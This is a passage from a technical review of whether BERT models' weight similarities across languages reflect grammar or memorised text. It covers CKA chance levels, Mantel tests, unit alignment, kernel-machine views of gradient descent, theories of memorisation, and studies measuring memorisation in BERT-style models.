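The corresponding value for biCKA takes a few lines of algebra (this reference's own calculation). Let W₁ and W₂ be independent matrices with n rows and p columns, filled with random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The product W₂ᵀW₁ has p² entries. Each is a sum of n independent products and has an expected square of n, so

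E‖W₂ᵀW₁‖² = np²

and in the same way

E‖W₂W₁ᵀ‖² = n²p

When a matrix is multiplied by itself, the p entries on the diagonal of W₁ᵀW₁ are sums of n squares, with an expected square of n² + 2n. The other p(p − 1) entries have an expected square of n. Together this gives

E‖W₁ᵀW₁‖² = p(n² + 2n) + p(p − 1)n = np(n + p + 1)

The row and column scores have the same denominator, so biCKA is approximately

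(np² + n²p) / (2np(n + p + 1)) = (n + p) / (2(n + p + 1)) ≈ ½

For large matrices, the numerator and denominator stay close to their expected values, and subtracting the averages makes a negligible difference. The row and column scores average about 0.5 whatever the shape of the matrix. BERT's square attention matrices score about 0.5 for both rows and columns, while a feed-forward matrix with 3,072 rows and 768 columns scores about 0.2 for its rows and 0.8 for its columns. Two untrained BERTs would therefore have a biCKA of about 0.5 in every layer.

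If every pair of trained models had the same chance level, it would do no harm, because the ranking of the pairs would stay the same. But the level varies with the matrices. Josse and Holmes (2013), in *Tests of independence and Beyond*, review the RV coefficient, an older statistic that Murphy and colleagues point out is equivalent to this form of CKA. If the rows of one matrix are shuffled at random, the expected score is

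E = √(β₁β₂) / (n − 1), where β = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The numbers λ are the squares of a matrix's singular values and describe how strongly the matrix stretches its input in each independent direction. Together they form the matrix's spectrum, which doesn't change when its rows or columns are reordered. β is roughly the number of directions that contribute substantially to the stretching. It is 1 if only one direction contributes, 768 if 768 directions contribute equally, and about 384 for a random 768 × 768 matrix.

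If two trained value matrices each have a β of 384, their chance score is 0.50. Two matrices with a β of 192 have a chance score of 0.25, and a mixed pair has a chance score of 0.35. The two matrices with a β of 192 therefore score lower with each other than with a matrix whose spectrum is quite different, even though their own spectra are equally concentrated. A high chance score means that both spectra are spread out, not that they are alike.

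So a single number per model could put all 78 pairs in order. That order would follow grammatical similarity if the models with spread-out spectra were those for languages that share many features with the rest. For example, if the Turkish and Persian models had unusually concentrated spectra, their pairs would have low scores, and those pairs also rank low for grammatical similarity. The correlation among the 20 pairs without either language could arise in a similar way, largely from concentrated spectra in the French and Finnish models and spread-out spectra in the Romanian and Russian ones.

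Grammar may also affect the spectrum. A language with strict word order may need fewer directions in some matrices, though this is only a guess. Storing many unrelated passages might require more directions. The amount of text, the length of training and the size of the vocabulary could also matter. Someone could compute β for each of the thirteen models, predict the 78 scores from the formula, and check whether the differences between the actual and predicted scores still correlate with grammar.

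*Exact first moments of the RV coefficient by invariant orthogonal integration* (2022) shows that the distribution of chance scores is also skewed towards high values, and more so when the spectra themselves are skewed. A test that assumes a normal distribution would therefore classify too many high chance scores as significant.

Debiased CKA is a corrected version of CKA that in effect leaves out each row's similarity with itself. It averages zero for unrelated matrices and can be negative. Murphy and colleagues used both versions to compare image-recognition networks' activations for a set of pictures with recordings of brain activity from people looking at the same pictures. When they shuffled which recording belonged to which picture, the ordinary CKA score barely changed, but the debiased score fell to zero. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports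 that ordinary CKA even rose when the researchers added random noise to a model's activations or broke the correspondence between examples.

*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that a popular corrected estimate of similarity can be far too low when researchers have only a sample of a network's units. This should matter little for weight matrices, where every unit is available. Debiased scores between independently initialised BERTs should average zero for every pair of languages, so a clear correlation between the scores and grammar would point to shared initial weights.

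### How the thirteen models differ

The 2023 study mostly does not document whether any of the models share initial weights. The exception among its sources is the paper on the Russian model, *Adaptation of Deep Bidirectional Multilingual Transformers for Russian Language* (Kuratov and Arkhipov, 2019). It describes copying every weight except the token embedding table from multilingual BERT, which Google had trained on the hundred languages with the largest Wikipedias. Kuratov and Arkhipov then trained the model further on Russian text, about 80% of it from Wikipedia and the rest from news. With the copied weights, the model needed 250,000 steps to reach a level that took a randomly initialised one about 800,000.

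One adapted model is not enough to explain the correlation, because the Russian model shares a starting point with another of the thirteen only if that one also began from multilingual BERT. The Russian model is still hard to compare with the others, since its weights had already adapted to many other languages before it specialised in Russian. It also has a vocabulary of about 120,000 tokens, four times that of the English model, so it has roughly 180 million weights instead of 110 million. Zhu and colleagues' tests could show which of the 78 pairs, if any, share initial weights.

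Models from the same developer may resemble each other because of similar software and settings. Stefan Schweter published the Italian, French and Turkish models, Deepset the German one, and the National Library of Sweden the Swedish one. If sharing a developer made Schweter's three models more alike, the Italian and French pair would strengthen the link between similar weights and similar grammar, but the two pairs with Turkish would weaken it. A shared developer is therefore unlikely to explain the overall result. The Spanish model's name indicates that it was trained with whole-word masking, which hides all the pieces of a chosen word together.

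The amount of available text is a more plausible confound. Several Romance and Germanic languages have a great deal of digital text and are also grammatically similar to one another. If more text or longer training spreads out the spectra, models for these languages would have higher similarity scores with one another regardless of what they had learned about grammar. The subject matter and age of the texts also differ, as does the treatment of capital letters. With one model per language, no statistical adjustment can separate all these influences.

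Grammar is also tied to ancestry and contact. Eleven of the thirteen languages are Indo-European, and the four Romance and four Germanic languages each inherited much of their grammar and many words from a common source. Neighbouring languages also borrow from each other. Finnish and Persian are the most useful cases because their grammar and ancestry diverge. Finnish is unrelated to English and Swedish but belongs to the same syntactic group. Persian is related to both but is grouped with Turkish by syntax. If grammar affects the similarity between models more than ancestry does, the English and Swedish models should be more similar to the Finnish model than to the Persian one. Two languages are too few to establish this, but the scores for those pairs would be worth reporting.

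### Seventy-eight pairs from thirteen models

Ruzzetti and colleagues used Student's t-test to judge whether their correlations were significant. This treats the 78 pairs as independent observations, but each model appears in twelve of them, so anything unusual about the Turkish model, for example, would affect twelve scores. With 78 independent observations, a correlation of about 0.29 is significant at their 0.01 level. With only 13, one per model, it would have to be about 0.68, slightly more than the highest correlation they found across all pairs. The appropriate threshold probably lies between the two.

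The Mantel test deals with this dependence. The statistician Nathan Mantel published it in 1967, when researchers wanted to know whether cases of diseases such as leukaemia that occurred close together in time also occurred close together in space. Applied to the BERT models, the test would start from two tables, one with the biCKA score of each pair of models and one with the grammatical similarity of each pair of languages. The steps are:

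1. Compute the correlation between the two tables.
2. Reassign the language names in one table at random, so that the Turkish model's twelve scores might all move to Greek.
3. Compute the correlation again, and repeat this thousands of times.
4. Take as the p-value the share of reassignments that give a correlation at least as high as the real one.

Shuffling the names keeps each model's scores together, so an odd model is just as odd in the reshuffled tables. Shuffling the 78 scores freely would separate each model's scores and make the real correlation look more surprising than it is. For the comparison of two groups of languages, the names should be shuffled only within each group. Four Romance languages and five others can then be rearranged in 2,880 ways, few enough to check every one.

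The team also examined 84 correlations for syntax and highlighted the highest, which may be high partly by chance. The Mantel test can account for this by recording the highest of the 84 correlations after each reassignment and comparing the real maximum with those values. The four matrices with correlations above 0.5 are in neighbouring layers, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but neighbouring layers of one model may also be similar for reasons unrelated to syntax.

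A low p-value would not identify the cause, since differences in the amount of training text would produce one as easily as differences in grammar. A variant, the partial Mantel test, measures the correlation that remains after allowing for a third table, such as one showing how closely the languages are related. Researchers disagree about how reliable these tests are for languages. *Future Tense and Economic Decisions*, which used them to study whether grammar is related to saving behaviour, cites a simulation in which Mantel tests gave false positives when cultural traits spread between neighbours. It also cites work that found them more likely than ordinary regression to miss a real relationship. Thirteen European and western Asian languages are a difficult case for such tests because they have long borrowed from one another.

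### Aligning the units before comparing them

Researchers can also try to find a common order for the units of two models. Verma and Elbayad did this for English with five models from *The MultiBERTs* (2021), a set of BERT reproductions that differ in their initial weights and in the order of the training data. They fed about 100,000 sentences from books to two of the models and recorded how each unit responded to each token. Then they looked for the one-to-one pairing of units with the highest total correlation. For attention, they first found the best pairing of numbers within every possible pair of heads, and then the best pairing of heads.

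Averaging the weights of the two models provides a check on this result. Without alignment, the averaged model predicts masked words very poorly because it mixes units with different functions. Aligning the feed-forward and attention units before averaging reduced the model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain its predictions are, almost sevenfold. So separately trained BERTs have units with similar functions in different positions.

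Even after alignment, paired units were only weakly correlated, with an average no higher than 0.3 in any layer, although the models had the same design and had learned from the same English text. One model may use several units to do what another does with one, in which case no one-to-one pairing can work. Verma and Elbayad also tried reordering the 768 numbers that run through the whole model, but every order they tried made the averaged model worse than leaving the numbers as they were. They did not test a random order, which should do as well as the original one according to Zhu and colleagues' theorem.

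Since two English models match only this well, models of different languages, such as Italian and Spanish, are unlikely to match better. A low score between them would therefore not show that they have learned different things.

Aligning models of different languages is harder because the method needs both models to respond to the same input, and an Italian and a Spanish BERT have different vocabularies. Researchers could use translated sentences and either pair words with the same meaning or average over each sentence. But translations match more literally between similar languages, so models of those languages would align better and score higher partly because of the method. Choosing the best of a vast number of pairings also raises the score of unrelated models. To measure by how much, researchers would have to run the same procedure on deliberately mismatched sentences.

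Comparing activations instead of weights avoids some of these problems. As Ruzzetti and colleagues mention, Vulić and others had already used CKA to compare the activations of BERT models for different languages on pairs of translated words, and found higher scores for more similar languages. Permutation symmetry doesn't affect this comparison, because each row corresponds to the same translation pair in both models and CKA ignores the order of the columns. But the result depends on which words are chosen, unlike a comparison of weights.

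### A comparison that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would train all the models from scratch with the same design, software, vocabulary size and amount of text, and use several random seeds for each language. Comparing models that differ only in their seed shows how much two models differ when the language and text stay the same, which we need to know to judge whether the difference between a Spanish and a Turkish model is large.

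The MultiBERTs already make one such check possible. Any two of them were trained on the same text and learned the same grammar, so a score that measures grammar or training text should be much higher for them than for an English and a Turkish model. Because the seeds are independent, Zhu and colleagues' theorem implies that biCKA will not pass this check by matching units. If two English models are no more similar than an English and a Turkish model, the 2023 correlations cannot straightforwardly reflect shared grammar.

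Training with several random seeds would not separate grammar from memorised text, because both stay the same from one seed to the next. Researchers would need to vary the grammar and the text independently. They could divide a large English corpus into two halves, A and B, with no passages in common. A program could then make a second version of each half with the verb after its object, turning "the dog chased the cat" into "the dog the cat chased". This would give four bodies of text, with each half in both normal and verb-last order. The two languages would have the same words, topics and ancestry, and differ only in word order.

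The crucial comparison is between a model trained on A in normal order and two others, one trained on B in normal order and one trained on A with the verb last. If the weights mainly encode general grammar, the first model should be more similar to the one trained on B. If they mainly store text, it should be more similar to the one trained on A with the verb last. Moving the verbs breaks up some stored sentences, but phrases such as "the old dog" stay intact. A model that has learned only which words tend to occur together, regardless of order, should show little difference, since those combinations are much the same in all four texts.

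The table gives predictions for this and three other comparisons, assuming that the researchers align the units first and correct the scores for chance. "Set-up" covers everything about training except the language and the text, including any shared initial weights.

| Comparison | General grammar | Stored text | Knowledge of word combinations | Set-up only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two seeds of one language and text, against two languages | One language more similar | One language more similar | One language more similar | No difference |
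| Same language: same text, against separate texts | Little difference | Same text more similar | Little difference if topics match | No difference |
| Same order with separate texts, against same text in two orders | Same order more similar | Same text more similar | Little difference | No difference |
| Several languages, parallel texts | Similarity follows grammar | Similarity follows how literally the texts match | Similarity follows how closely word meanings match | No relation to language |

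The last comparison is the closest to the 2023 study, but it is the least decisive because similar grammar, literal translation and matching word meanings tend to occur together. It could still show whether the result with artificial word orders carries over to real languages. Verb position is also only one part of grammar, and it can be read directly from a stored sentence. A similar experiment on agreement would need two versions of the texts, one in which verbs agree with their subjects and another in which they agree with, say, their objects.

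Models trained on the same word order could well be more similar in some layers, and models trained on the same text more similar in others. The size of each effect, compared with the difference between seeds, would then indicate how much grammar and stored text each contribute to the similarity in each layer. It would not measure how much of each the weights contain, since a model could store a great deal of text in a form that CKA does not detect.

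## Whether stored examples and general rules exclude each other in theory

In one exact sense, every weight matrix trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps, consists of training examples, even if the model has learned a perfect rule. The comparisons proposed above treat general grammar and stored text as competing explanations, but in this sense both can be true of the same weights.

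### A weight matrix as a sum of training examples

A linear layer multiplies its input x, a list of numbers, by a weight matrix W to give the output y = Wx. All six main matrices in a BERT layer work this way. Training also needs a loss L, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. The weight Wᵢⱼ connects the input number xⱼ to the output number yᵢ, so a small change in that weight affects the loss at the rate

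∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂L/∂yᵢ) · xⱼ

Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If η is the step size and e = −η ∂L/∂y is the error signal for this example, the matrix changes from W to

W + e xᵀ

The term e xᵀ is an outer product, a table with one entry for every pairing of a number in e with a number in x. If the matrix starts as W₀, training turns it into

W = W₀ + Σₜ eₜxₜᵀ

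with one term for each training input xₜ. For a new input x, the layer's output is therefore

Wx = W₀x + Σₜ eₜ (xₜ · x)

The dot product xₜ · x is large when the training input xₜ is similar to the new input x. The output is the contribution of the initial weights plus a sum of old error signals, each weighted by how similar its training input is to the new one.

Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) call this the dual form of a linear layer in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*. Mathematicians have known it since the 1960s. BERT's developers used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales the step for each weight separately. BERT's terms are therefore not plain outer products, but each update still comes from a batch of training examples.

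As a small example of such a sum, suppose a layer has to choose a verb form. A positive output means the plural ("bark") and a negative one means the singular ("barks"). The first input number is 1 if the noun ends in -s and −1 if it doesn't. The second is 1 for "dog" or "dogs", and the third is 1 for "cat" or "cats". The layer trains on "dogs", which is (1, 1, 0) with a target of 1, and "cat", which is (−1, 0, 1) with a target of −1. The weights start at zero, so both outputs do too. With half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.5, the error signals are 0.5 and −0.5.

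| | Ending | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added by "dogs" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Added by "cat" | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Final weights | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The invented noun "gorps" is encoded as (1, 0, 0), and the layer correctly classifies it as plural, with an output of 1. The dual form gives the same output, since "gorps" has a dot product of 1 with "dogs" and −1 with "cat", and the two examples contribute 0.5 each. The layer also classifies "cats" and "dog" correctly, with outputs of 0.5 and −0.5.

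Now suppose the input has no number for the ending, and "dogs", "cat" and "gorps" are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The same training gives the weights 0.5, −0.5 and 0. The output for "gorps" is 0, so the layer has learned a look-up table. Both matrices are sums of the same two training examples, but the examples overlap only in the first, where their contributions to the weight for the ending add up to a rule.

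A matrix can also combine a general rule with memorised exceptions. Suppose each noun again has its own input number as well as one for its ending. The layer trains on n regular nouns and on "oxen", which is plural but has no -s. If gradient descent starts from zero and continues until every answer is exactly right, the weight for the ending settles at (n − 1)/(n + 2). This is 0.25 with two regular nouns and 0.997 with a thousand. With a thousand, the weight for "oxen" is 1.997, which outweighs its misleading ending, while each regular noun's own weight is 0.003 in size. The layer therefore classifies regular nouns almost entirely by their endings and has memorised "oxen" as an exception.

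In this example the ending was part of the input from the start. BERT starts with random numbers for each token, so it has to learn anything comparable during training. Its later layers receive whatever the earlier layers compute, so the question is whether training leads the earlier layers to give plural subjects a shared feature.

### What trained networks do with the sum

Irie and colleagues recorded every input to the linear layers of small networks during training, so they could calculate the dot product of each recorded input with a new one. One network recognised handwritten digits with 97% accuracy. When it correctly identified a 6, some of the most similar training inputs came from images of 0. But when they added up the similarities for each digit, the digit with the highest total in the last layer matched the network's answer for about 85% of the images it classified correctly.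 The answers seem to have come more from many small contributions than from the closest stored image.

They also trained an older type of text-generating network on Wikipedia articles and gave it a sentence about a warship beginning "Her principal role". The most similar training inputs came from articles on other warships and included phrases such as "Her main battery guns" and "Her secondary armament". A sentence about the singer Nina Simone with the phrase "Her first hit song" was not among them, so similarity here depended on topic as well as sentence structure. A few selected passages cannot show how much each matters in general.

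Irie and colleagues remark that nothing is forgotten in the dual form, since every training input stays in the sum. However, the network may no longer be able to use every input. When they trained a network on digits and then on pictures of clothing, its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45% because the clothing images interfered with the terms from the digits, which were all still in the sum.

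In general, no one can recover the separate terms from the finished matrix, because many different sums give the same total. BERT processed about 130 billion words in forty passes over its training data, but each of its square attention matrices has only about 590,000 entries, so almost all of the terms must be mixed together.

### Whole networks as kernel machines

The dual form covers one layer at a time. Domingos (2020) extended the idea to entire networks in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*. A kernel machine stores training examples and computes its output for a new input by adding up their contributions, weighted by a similarity measure called a kernel.

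His argument starts from the effect of one very small training step. Let ∇y(x) be the gradient of the network's output for x, a list of how much the output would change with each weight. A step on a training example xᵢ shifts the weights along ∇y(xᵢ), so it changes the output for x in proportion to ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ). Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives

y(x) = b + Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ), where K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ) dt

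Here b is the output of the untrained network, t is training time, and aᵢ reflects how large the error on example i was during training. Two inputs are similar under this kernel if changes to the weights would affect their outputs in the same way. Domingos concludes that deep networks are approximately equivalent to a method that "simply memorizes the data", and he doubts the common view that they discover new representations.

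The result is less like an ordinary kernel machine than the formula suggests, because the coefficient aᵢ for each training example is not fixed. It is an average weighted by similarity to the query, so it changes with every query, as Domingos acknowledges. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find this dependence hard to interpret. They show that, strictly, gradient descent yields a kernel machine for the rate of change of the output at each moment, with a kernel that keeps changing.

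The proof also assumes infinitely small training steps. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, found that this assumption causes significant error at the step sizes people use in practice. They then derived an exact version for ordinary step sizes. In general, it requires a separate kernel machine for each step, but for classifiers with the usual loss, they combined these into one. A modified form of the mathematical claim therefore holds, at least for classifiers, and they confirmed it numerically on small networks.

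The conclusion about memorisation is harder to defend. The kernel depends on the gradients along the path that training took, so it includes whatever the network has learned about which inputs are alike. Domingos points out that inputs can be far apart and still have similar gradients, as the peaks of a sine wave do. In a network that had learned subject-verb agreement, "the dogs near the gate" and "the isometries near the gate" could be similar under the kernel. The theorem would hold for that network and also for one that had learned a table of word pairs, so it does not favour the memory hypothesis over the grammar hypothesis.

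Domingos expects networks to do poorly far from their training examples, as kernel methods often do. Courtois and colleagues found that networks trained to recover a shape from its boundary did fail on shapes too different from those in training. In simpler tasks, however, the networks found the correct solution. The same algebra applies to both results, so how far a network generalises also depends on the task and on the kernel it ends up with.

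### A language model built as a memory

Zanzotto, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2025), in *MeMo*, constructed a text-generating model that really is a memory of sequences. Ruzzetti also led the 2023 study of BERT's weights. In its simplest version, the model gives each token a random vector and represents a sequence of four tokens by joining shortened versions of their vectors. Its single matrix is a sum of outer products, each linking a sequence s to the token y that followed it:

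C = Σ s yᵀ

This layer has the same form as the trained layer above, but the builders write the terms in directly instead of using gradient descent. Their example is the sentence "He enrolled in the mathematics and physics teaching diploma program". Given "in the mathematics and", the model produces "physics" with a weight of 1. Given "in the mathematics or", which is not in its training text, it still produces "physics" with a weight of 0.75, because three of the four tokens match. Stacking several such layers lets the model store longer sequences. Since the builders know which terms each text added, they can also make the model forget that text.

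Zanzotto and colleagues describe the partial match as a first kind of generalisation, but it would not help with subject-verb agreement. Suppose the model has stored "dogs near the gate" followed by "bark", and "dog near the gate" followed by "barks". Given "isometries near the gate", it matches three tokens of each sequence and gives both verb forms a weight of 0.75. The vectors for "dogs" and "isometries" are random, so they share nothing that would break the tie. In BERT, training changes the token vectors, so those for plural nouns can become similar.

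### When accuracy requires memorisation

The "oxen" example illustrates a more general argument in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019). Feldman asks whether a learner could be as accurate as possible without memorising training examples. He uses memorisation in essentially the counterfactual sense, where a correct answer depends on having trained on that very example.

Feldman treats the data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as photographs of different species from different angles. In a long-tailed distribution, a few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare, so many appear in the training set only once. Some of these are so rare that memorising them is of little use, because they will hardly ever appear again, but others are just common enough to matter in future. A single example is not enough to distinguish the two kinds, so a learner has to memorise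 both to avoid losing accuracy on the useful ones.

His main theorem puts a price on failing to do so:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of single examples the model gets wrong)

The factor τ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once in the training set. Feldman gives the example of 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. In a training set of 50,000 examples, about 17% would be the only example from their subpopulation. A learner that did not fit these examples would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible learner, whose error rate would be around 15% with ten equally common classes.

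Word frequencies also roughly follow Zipf's law, which makes the argument relevant to language. But it applies only where a learner can't infer the right answer from the rest of the data. A learner that knows the rule for regular plurals doesn't need to memorise which verb form goes with a rare regular noun, but it does need to memorise that "oxen" is plural, or which of two meanings a rare word has. Even a model with excellent grammar should therefore contain some memorised examples, and finding them is not evidence that it lacks grammatical rules.

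Feldman's theorem concerns classification. According to a survey of this research, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far such theoretical results apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument, suggesting that memorising rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of them.

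### Generalising from facts learned by rote

Memorised material can also become the basis for generalisation later. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) tested this with invented facts, such as "Cody Ross is the mother of Gene Finley". They first took pretrained text-generating models and trained them to repeat the two names with a meaningless marker between them. Each of five relations, such as "mother" or "author", had its own marker and a hundred facts. After twenty passes through the data, the models had memorised the pairs, but nothing in this training showed which relation each marker stood for.

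The researchers then trained the models on half of the facts with an ordinary question, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?", and tested them on the other half with the same question. After one pass of training, the probability of the correct name in these tests rose from 0.18 to 0.79 for a model with 1.5 billion weights. The model had learned to treat the marker as standing for the relation, and could then use pairs it had only memorised. For the "author" relation, eight passes over a single fact with a single question were enough to bring accuracy on new wordings to about 75%.

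More rote learning led to better generalisation. The model's accuracy on new wordings was 35% when it had seen the author facts three times before the second stage, and 98% when it had seen them twenty times. During the rote stage, its activations for different relations also became easier to tell apart, so some structure was already forming. Models that memorised the pairs without the marker did not generalise.

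The gains were smaller when the task required more than rewording. After training on some reversed facts, accuracy on reversing the others rose from 0 to 26%. Accuracy on questions that combined two facts rose from 14% to 36%, and only after the full twenty passes. The model reached 95% on these questions when both facts were in the prompt.

These models had already learned English, including what a question about someone's mother means. The experiment therefore shows that a model can apply general knowledge to memorised facts, but not that memorising sentences produces knowledge of grammar.

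### The exemplar debate in linguistics

Linguists have had a similar dispute about how children learn language. *Against stored abstractions* (Ambridge, 2019) defended a radical version of exemplar theory, in which speakers store only the particular words and sentences they have heard, and no categories such as "noun" or rules for the past tense. In this theory, speakers produce each new form by drawing on many stored examples, weighted by similarity.

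He gave two main reasons. One is that rules and categories fail to separate possible forms from impossible ones. English has the past tenses "netted" and "bet" but not "setted", and "John frightened Bill" is fine while "John laughed Bill" is not. The other is evidence that people remember specific examples. For example, they do better with word sequences they have often heard, and prefer new past-tense forms that resemble existing ones.

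In *Syntax and the failure of analogical generalisation*, Adger replied with the sentence "Anson kept the picture in the shed". It can mean that Anson stored the picture there, or that he held on to the picture that was in the shed. By analogy, "Which shed did Anson keep the picture in?" should have both meanings, but it has only the first. In the second meaning, "in the shed" is part of the noun phrase "the picture in the shed", and English does not allow a question about something inside such a phrase. This is not visible in the surface forms. Adger also notes that children hear at most two possessors before a noun, as in "my neighbour's cat's tail", yet adults accept any number.

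Other replies drew on psychology and neuroscience. People tend to reuse a sentence structure they have just heard, even with different words. *An exemplar model should be able to explain all syntactic priming phenomena* (Messenger, Hardy and Coumel, 2020) argues that Ambridge's account cannot explain this without abstract structure. *Abstractions are good for brains and machines* (Schuler, Kodner and Caplan, 2020) cites experiments in which monkeys sorted images that blended cats and dogs. Some neurons responded to particular images and others to the category, so the brain appears to store both. The paper adds that neural networks, including BERT, work by compressing their training data rather than keeping detailed records of it.

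In *Abstractions made of exemplars*, Ambridge (2020) changed his mind and accepted that the contrast is "something of a false dichotomy". He now proposes that people store the exemplars they hear, subject to decay and interference, and also re-represent them at several levels of abstraction, as BERT and GPT-3 do. He still regards categories such as "determiner" as approximations that linguists find readable. In *Abstraction via exemplars?*, Misra and Kim (2023) also argue that abstraction can arise from compressed exemplars, based on how BERT handles invented words.

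This answers Adger's objection only if the new representations include phrase structure, because he showed that analogy between surface forms is not enough. An account can meet the objection by making similarity depend on whether "in the shed" belongs to the noun phrase, but grammar is then part of the measure of similarity, as it would be in a kernel for a network that had mastered agreement. The remaining disagreement is then partly about what to call a rule.

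BERT fits the second part of Ambridge's proposal better than the first. Its layers represent a sentence at several levels, but it has no separate store of its training sentences. Each training sentence affected the weights, but most can remain only as small contributions to sums from which they can no longer be identified.

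## Measuring how much BERT-style models memorise

Ruzzetti and Ranaldi, who raised the doubt about comparing BERT's weights, also worked on two studies that seemed to show BERT doing better on text it had already seen. Both studies relied on indirect evidence. Other researchers have looked for memorised text more directly, mostly to find out whether a model trained on private documents is safe to publish.

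### Restoring the words of a test sentence

Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and Zanzotto (2023), in *PreCog*, proposed a score for how well BERT's pre-training covers a given sentence. They blank out one token at a time, take BERT's 100 most probable guesses for the blank, and count how often the true token is among them. For a sentence x with T tokens, the score is

PreCog(x) = (1/T) Σᵢ δ(xᵢ is among the 100 top guesses for position i)

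where δ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. For example, "The dogs near the gate bark at strangers." has nine tokens, counting the full stop. If the guesses include the true token everywhere except at "gate" and "strangers", the score is 7/9, or 78%. A hundred guesses are only a third of a percent of BERT's token list, but they will nearly always include "the" or a full stop where one fits.

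The team then fine-tuned BERT (trained it further on labelled examples) for the tasks in GLUE, a collection of English tests such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. They sorted the test examples into five bins by PreCog score and compared BERT's accuracy across the bins. The correlation between score and accuracy was 0.97, compared with 0.90 for a simpler measure, the share of a sentence's words that are in BERT's vocabulary. The team concluded that memorisation of pre-training examples "plays a very important role" in BERT's performance.

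With only five points, the difference between 0.90 and 0.97 could easily be due to chance. Averaging thousands of examples into each bin also hides how weakly the score predicts whether BERT gets a single example right. Two thirds of the examples come from one task, which uses pairs of questions from the website Quora. On that task, BERT was right on 84.0% of the examples that scored above 80% and on 81.2% of the rest. BERT was more accurate on the high-scoring examples in all eight tasks with reported figures, by 0.8 to 8.1 percentage points.

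The larger problem is that BERT can restore a missing word in a sentence it never saw in pre-training. Short, conventional sentences are easy to complete, and they may also be easy to classify. Grammar raises the score too, because a model that has learned to use a plural verb after "dogs" has fewer candidates for the missing word. A high score could therefore come from linguistic structure or from memorised examples.

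Two GLUE tasks allow a rough check of whether PreCog mainly measures exposure to training text. QNLI pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia, which BERT trained on, while the Quora task uses questions from a site that was not in BERT's training text. If PreCog mainly measured exposure, QNLI should have far more high-scoring examples, but the shares are almost equal, at 34% for QNLI and 35% for Quora. Wikipedia sentences contain more names and dates, which are hard to guess, and this may offset an advantage from exposure. In that case, the score depends on difficulty about as much as on exposure.

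Ranaldi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check how much of the test material was in the training corpus. One could search the corpus for each test sentence and its close variants. Another option is to compute the same score with a model trained on different text and subtract it from the original score, which would remove most of the effect of predictability.

### Sentences from the dark web

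Ranaldi, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2022), in *The Dark Side of the Language*, looked for text that BERT was very unlikely to have seen. They found it on the dark web, which ordinary browsers and search engines do not reach. An existing collection provided 571 texts in each of five groups: legal drug pages, illegal drug pages, forums about legal activities, forums about illegal activities, and, from the ordinary web, drug-related eBay listings. In each task, a model classified texts into one of two groups. In the hardest version, it was trained on the drug pages and tested on distinguishing legal from illegal forums.

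The team compared BERT with much simpler networks. One adds up GloVe vectors, ready-made lists of numbers that represent individual words. Another, called KERMIT, uses parse trees, diagrams of a sentence's grammatical structure. Its parser had learned from only about a million words. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over five splits of the data into training and test texts. Guessing would score 50%.

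| Model | eBay or legal drugs | Legal or illegal drugs | Legal or illegal forums | Trained on drugs, tested on forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KERMIT | 90.5 | 79.0 | 66.6 | 58.4 |
| GloVe and KERMIT combined | 93.5 | 83.1 | 66.2 | 54.3 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 94.4 | 84.4 | 65.2 | 50.7 |
| BERT, after masked-word training on the training texts | 95.4 | 83.8 | 71.0 | 51.7 |
| BERT, after masked-word training on all texts | 97.4 | 89.7 | 72.4 | 55.6 |

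Fine-tuned BERT did about as well as the combined network on the first three tasks and worse on the last. It did better than that network on the first three only after domain adaptation, which is further masked language modelling on the new texts. The gain was largest when those texts included the unlabelled test texts. The team suggest that huge training corpora help transformers because they contain many of the sentences the models later process.

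The tasks are a poor test of that idea because they require little knowledge of language. A simple statistical classifier given only the part of speech of each word scored 83.7% on the drug pages and 64.3% on the forums. Fine-tuned BERT was less than one percentage point better. A tie between BERT and a smaller network on these tasks therefore does not show that BERT's grammar fails on new sentences. Each task also had only about 800 labelled training texts, which may be too few for a large network to show an advantage.

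The gain from training on all the texts may have other causes. Adding the test texts gave BERT over 40% more material about an unusual subject, full of product names and slang. In the drugs-to-forums task, training on all the texts was also the only way BERT saw forum text before the test. Training on the same amount of other dark-web text would show whether the particular test sentences mattered.

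A small follow-up points to memorisation during adaptation, not pre-training. Four people labelled twelve short texts as legal or illegal, and their agreement was barely better than chance. The fully adapted BERT misjudged just one of the twelve, in two of three runs. It correctly labelled "All times are UTC" as coming from an illegal page. Nothing in the phrase's meaning could reveal this, so BERT probably relied on stock wording that recurs on pages of the same site, which it would have learned from the new collection.

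### Searching clinical models for patient records

Hospital notes are useful for testing memorisation because a model can't work out a named patient's illness from general knowledge. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) trained BERT further on 1.2 million notes from an American intensive-care database, after inserting invented names because the database hides the real ones. They then gave BERT sentences such as "Mr. John Doe is a patient with ____" and ranked medical conditions by how well they filled the blank.

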